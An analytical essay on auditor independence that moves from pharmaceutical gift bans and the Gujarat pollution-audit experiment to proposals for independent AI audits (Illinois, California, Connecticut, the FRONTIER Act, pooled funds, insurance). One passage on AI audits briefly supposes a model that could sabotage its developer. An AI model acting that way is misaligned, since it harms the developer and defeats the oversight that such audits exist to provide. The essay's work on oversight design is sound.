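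The weak results for disclosure don't establish how well a public register works, because the three places in that group did not name doctors. Doctors there had no reason to fear that patients would learn about the lunches they had accepted.

### The cost of slower uptake

A gift ban can also keep patients from getting a better drug. According to Psychiatric News (2017), DeJong and her colleague Dudley warned in an editorial on Larkin's study that restricting sales visits carries risks if nothing replaces the education about new drugs that the visits provide.

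In King and Bearman's data, gift bans were associated with similar reductions in the odds of prescribing Vyvanse, Cymbalta and Invega, although the first two seemed to offer more over existing drugs. Vyvanse seemed harder to abuse than other stimulants and lasted longer, and Cymbalta also treated nerve pain. Invega, like Pristiq, was a close relative of an existing drug and offered little or no known advantage.

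Colleagues may have made up for some of this. In states with bans, King and Bearman's model predicts that a doctor whose peers did not prescribe Cymbalta would write 5.2 prescriptions for it a year, while one whose peers prescribed it often would write 10.2. In states without rules, doctors wrote about nine, and peers added less than one. Vyvanse showed a similar pattern, but Invega and Pristiq did not. The researchers conclude that doctors who heard less from companies learned about the better drugs from each other. But only about 8% of doctors had a peer by the study's main definition, which required the same medical school, graduation year, specialty and area. A doctor without well-informed colleagues might hear about a good drug later.

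The most worrying evidence suggests that limiting sales visits may slow doctors' response to safety warnings. A study described by the trade magazine MM&M found that doctors who rarely saw representatives were slower to adopt the new diabetes drug Januvia and slower to cut back on an older one, Avandia, after regulators required a prominent safety warning in 2007. Representatives of rival drugs had an incentive to mention that warning. AstraZeneca sponsored the study, and two of its former executives worked on it with a consulting firm, so the finding deserves the same caution as any sponsored trial. Practices that turn representatives away may also differ from others in how quickly they change any treatment.

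The harm from a delay depends on the drug. King and Bearman cite independent assessments that found more than 90% of newly approved drugs offered little or no advantage over existing ones, so for most new drugs, waiting does patients little harm and saves money. But the harm from a long delay in adopting one excellent drug could outweigh the savings on several mediocre ones. None of the drugs in either of King's studies was a major advance.

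Hospitals that limit sales visits can themselves supply some of the information doctors would have got from representatives. In academic detailing, trained visitors brief doctors on the evidence without selling anything. When the Madras Medical Group, a five-doctor practice in rural Oregon, stopped seeing representatives, it found sources of drug information outside the industry, according to Lexchin. It also started a monthly staff lunch to replace the companies' meals.

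### How large is the benefit?

The best estimate is still Larkin's 8.7%, a modest but worthwhile effect. If each changed prescription saved $100, a centre's patients and their insurers would save about $1,700 per promoted drug for every 1,000 prescriptions in its class. The centre would give up little more than free food. But the study did not measure patients' health, so the benefit researchers have shown is a shift towards cheaper drugs.

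The true effect on prescribing could be larger than Larkin measured, because some of the comparison doctors may have changed their prescribing too. Grennan and colleagues found that strict hospitals also reduce the meals that nearby doctors get.

That finding also counts against the objection that companies will spend the money on other doctors instead, at least within the same area. But companies can still reach the staff of a strict hospital in other ways, such as through colleagues at other practices whom they pay. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (Bhadraj and Mangalasserri, 2026), a review of 23 studies and policy documents, concludes that online detailing lets companies reach doctors more often, though in-person meetings remain central.

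Better enforcement of these policies might increase their benefit. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's conflict-of-interest policies. Lexchin found no research on whether institutions enforce such policies systematically, and the medical students' association stopped grading schools around 2017.

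## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an Indian experiment and new AI laws

An auditor has to visit the company she inspects, read its records and question its staff. Rules can't keep her away from it the way a hospital can keep doctors away from sales representatives, whom they don't need to meet to do their jobs. Rules could instead protect her judgment by governing who picks her, who pays her and who checks her work.

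The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market without this arrangement. A company that wants a favourable report can look for a lenient auditor, and auditors know that a reputation for strictness may lose them customers.

The credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example. Kalkar and colleagues recount how investors relied on the top grades that agencies gave to bundles of risky home loans, which lost their value when the housing market collapsed. This doesn't prove that the banks' fees caused the high grades, because the agencies may simply have misjudged the housing market.

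A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is better evidence. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A general difference in the agencies' methods would not easily explain that pattern.

Lawmakers have rarely changed who hires the auditor. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the energy company Enron had been paying its auditor millions for consulting before it collapsed in the early 2000s. Congress then limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

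### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a bigger change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. In the study, each plant's auditor, a private firm, visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

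The safeguards appeared strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator expected false numbers and only skimmed the reports.

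Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
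- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average fee where it had been:

*½ × 52,500 + ¼ × 40,000 + ¼ × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees*

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

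### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because inventing a passing reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

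Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system put readings within the legal limit 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system reduced this gap by 23.4 points, leaving

*28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points*

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but they did not disappear. For particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

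The reform influenced how auditors behaved and did not work only by attracting more honest ones. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. Firms that invented numbers for other clients measured more honestly at these plants, where their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.

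About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and correcting for the missing reports made little difference to the results.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. When the researchers surveyed the plants about six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

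The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution below one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to accurate reports only where they expected punishment, so an honest AI audit may also change little if nobody acts on it.

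Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody knows how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeat checks together. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

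The parts also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor on a generous fixed fee could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers, even with some repeat checks. If the state assigned auditors at random but paid them too little, they couldn't afford to take the samples. Adding up the effects of each part would therefore be misleading, even if someone had measured them separately.

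The bonuses began only in the second year, which provides some evidence about their effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no such jump at the other plants. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that repeat checks matter on their own. Auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients.

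Copying this system for AI would be hard. Two people can sample the same chimney and compare numbers, but no instrument measures whether a model would sabotage its developer. A second team could still repeat some of the work, such as rerunning a benchmark, attacking the same safeguards or checking whether the company keeps the logs it describes. For other questions, Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should say openly that no reliable method exists.

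Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. By contrast, few organisations can investigate a leading AI developer, and each investigation takes much longer than three days. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where getting to know a client is expensive, which would suit AI. But a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friends with the company's staff.

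### American laws on AI audits

Several American states have passed laws on outside audits of AI, and Congress is considering others. Many of them involve independent verification organisations, bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The table compares the main laws with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Where the result goes |
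|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, which barely read the reports | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials, who receive the report | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
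| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | A state agency, which can end a designation | The law requires no publication of audits |
| Connecticut's pilot | The company, if it wants certification | Usually the company | A state department, which approves up to five organisations | The company can use it in court |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department, which licenses auditors | Federal overseers |

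Under all four AI laws, as in Gujarat's old system, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Licensing auditors also doesn't check their results, as repeating part of an audit does. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates when they were inventing numbers.

Among these state laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to undergo audits. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

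The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. This rule would presumably exclude shareholders, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a firm like Accenture, which buys Anthropic's products and helps other companies use them. The rule also cannot remove the auditor's interest in being hired again next year.

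Illinois has better rules on publication. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, even when the audit's result is embarrassing, and state officials also receive both documents. Fines for breaking the law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

The auditor reports only on whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper (2026)). The developer writes its own framework, although the law requires it to cover certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). In Gujarat, regulators set the limits, whereas an AI developer may be able to make its audits easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

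### California, Connecticut and Congress

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. By 2028 a state agency must set the requirements for becoming an independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. The company may pay it at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

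That ban stops a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but the company can still hire a more lenient auditor next time. Market rates also offer little protection. In Gujarat, the market rate was well below the cost of a proper audit, because plants were buying favourable reports and saw no reason to pay for careful measurements.

SB 813 doesn't require audits, but one reason to get one is that it can help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a judge or jury may consider an audit that followed an approved standard, though it doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption made a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also gave careful developers less reason to seek an audit.

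A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from doing certain AI audits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Connecticut's pilot also makes verification voluntary and gives verified companies some help in lawsuits. The state sets the risk standards, as Gujarat's regulators did, so companies can't make verification easier by writing a weaker framework. With at most five approved organisations, companies will have fewer chances to find a lenient one. But organisations competing for the same few customers may still try to please them.

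The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises it and similar laws because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version of that bill with two rivals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

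### Europe's code and professional standards

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report to regulators on their models' risks, including any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code also describes when an independent assessment is necessary. Under the code, outside evaluators should get appropriate access, but it doesn't set up a central body to choose or pay them.

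The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that several AI developers belong to, describes outside checks as a complement to internal assessments "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, it can avoid an audit just when it expects a bad result.

Professional standards can address individual evaluators' conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues take their rule on shareholdings from guidance that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. They also cite that guidance on access, including cases where developers withhold information or allow too little time for a thorough test. But even if all evaluators sold their shares, their employers might still depend on winning more contracts from the developer.

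Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that when a developer withholds evidence and an evaluator can't see enough, the evaluator should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as the official result, alongside pass and fail. Developers would then gain less from hiding an embarrassing document, because the public would learn that they had not passed.

### A compulsory pooled fund

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is a pooled fund. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay fees into it, with larger fees for more complex assessments. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto those tests. A supervising body would inspect some evaluations at random, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

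Their main precedent is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies to fund the board, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies similarly pay fees for the FDA's reviews but run and pay for their own trials. A fund that also chose every evaluator would go further than either.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler version in 2025, which the developers' own industry body could start. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $100 billion, that is

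*0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million*

A single contribution of that size would equal about 70% of what METR raised from all its donors in six months. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period so that they didn't grow too close to one company.

The weakness of a voluntary fund is that the company can choose not to renew it. Meta set up a trust with $130 million to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company to add more. Members of such a board may judge an individual case freely and still worry about what will happen when the trust runs low.

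The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, is an example of how shared funding can reduce this problem. It gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's carmakers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. Carmakers would presumably welcome evidence that exhaust does little harm, and a regulator might welcome evidence that supports its rules, so a scientist who depends on both has less reason to please either.

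AI developers and a government could jointly fund research on how to test models, as carmakers and the government do with the institute. This arrangement is less suited to audits, because the institute studies pollution in general and doesn't decide whether a particular company has broken a rule. A finding about the health effects of exhaust applies to all carmakers, while an unfavorable audit hurts one developer and may help its rivals.

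Under any central fund, evaluators would have to please its administrator instead of the developers. If the administrator favored evaluators who shared one view of which AI risks matter, every audit might miss the same danger. Kalkar and colleagues themselves warn that evaluators and developers' staff already share social circles and ways of thinking. Supporters of competing private verifiers argue that competition would keep technical standards current, and a single buyer would weaken that pressure. Several administrators, or a right to a second opinion, might help. The fund would also need legal powers to obtain access.

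### Government evaluators

A government could instead employ the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests whether models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, how they affect users, and whether they can act on their own (UK AISI). Its staff don't need to win contracts from the companies whose models they test.

Public funding doesn't guarantee an evaluator enough access, as the institute found when it couldn't properly check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. European regulators may be in a stronger position. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed draft rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission could also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. OpenAI promised its evaluators similar access, but it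 would not face the same consequences for breaking that promise as for breaking a law.

The usual objections are cost and expertise. Scale AI argued that governments would need to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive. The company had a commercial reason to say so, because it was announcing an agreement to test models with the US government. But salary caps do make it hard for an agency to compete with AI developers for staff, and a new government can cut the agency's budget.

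A government may also have its own reasons to want a particular result. Officials may not want to hear that a model is unsafe if their own agencies use it or if they see AI as a race with another country. Publishing the methods and letting outsiders repeat the tests would make pressure from officials easier to spot, though tests involving weapons may have to stay secret.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

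The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay for any harm from a model for which the developer was liable, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money, which a lenient auditor may not.

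An old precedent comes from Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie describe how the association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices.

Boiler explosions killed people one workplace at a time, so an insurer could learn from past accidents and afford to pay for the next one. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be global and affect many people at once. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of insurance and faces a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safety measure that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by

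*0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million a year*

but reduces the insurer's expected payout by only

*0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year*

The insurer would have little reason to insist on a measure that cost $50 million, even though the public would gain $500 million from it. Requiring more insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer can cover an unlimited loss. Insurance is therefore better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's data.

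It also works only where courts hold developers responsible for the harm, which is why Koivula and Tlaie call for clear liability laws first. An insurer has no particular reason to publish what its inspectors find, so unless the law required it to, customers and researchers might learn less from its inspections than from the redacted audits in Illinois.
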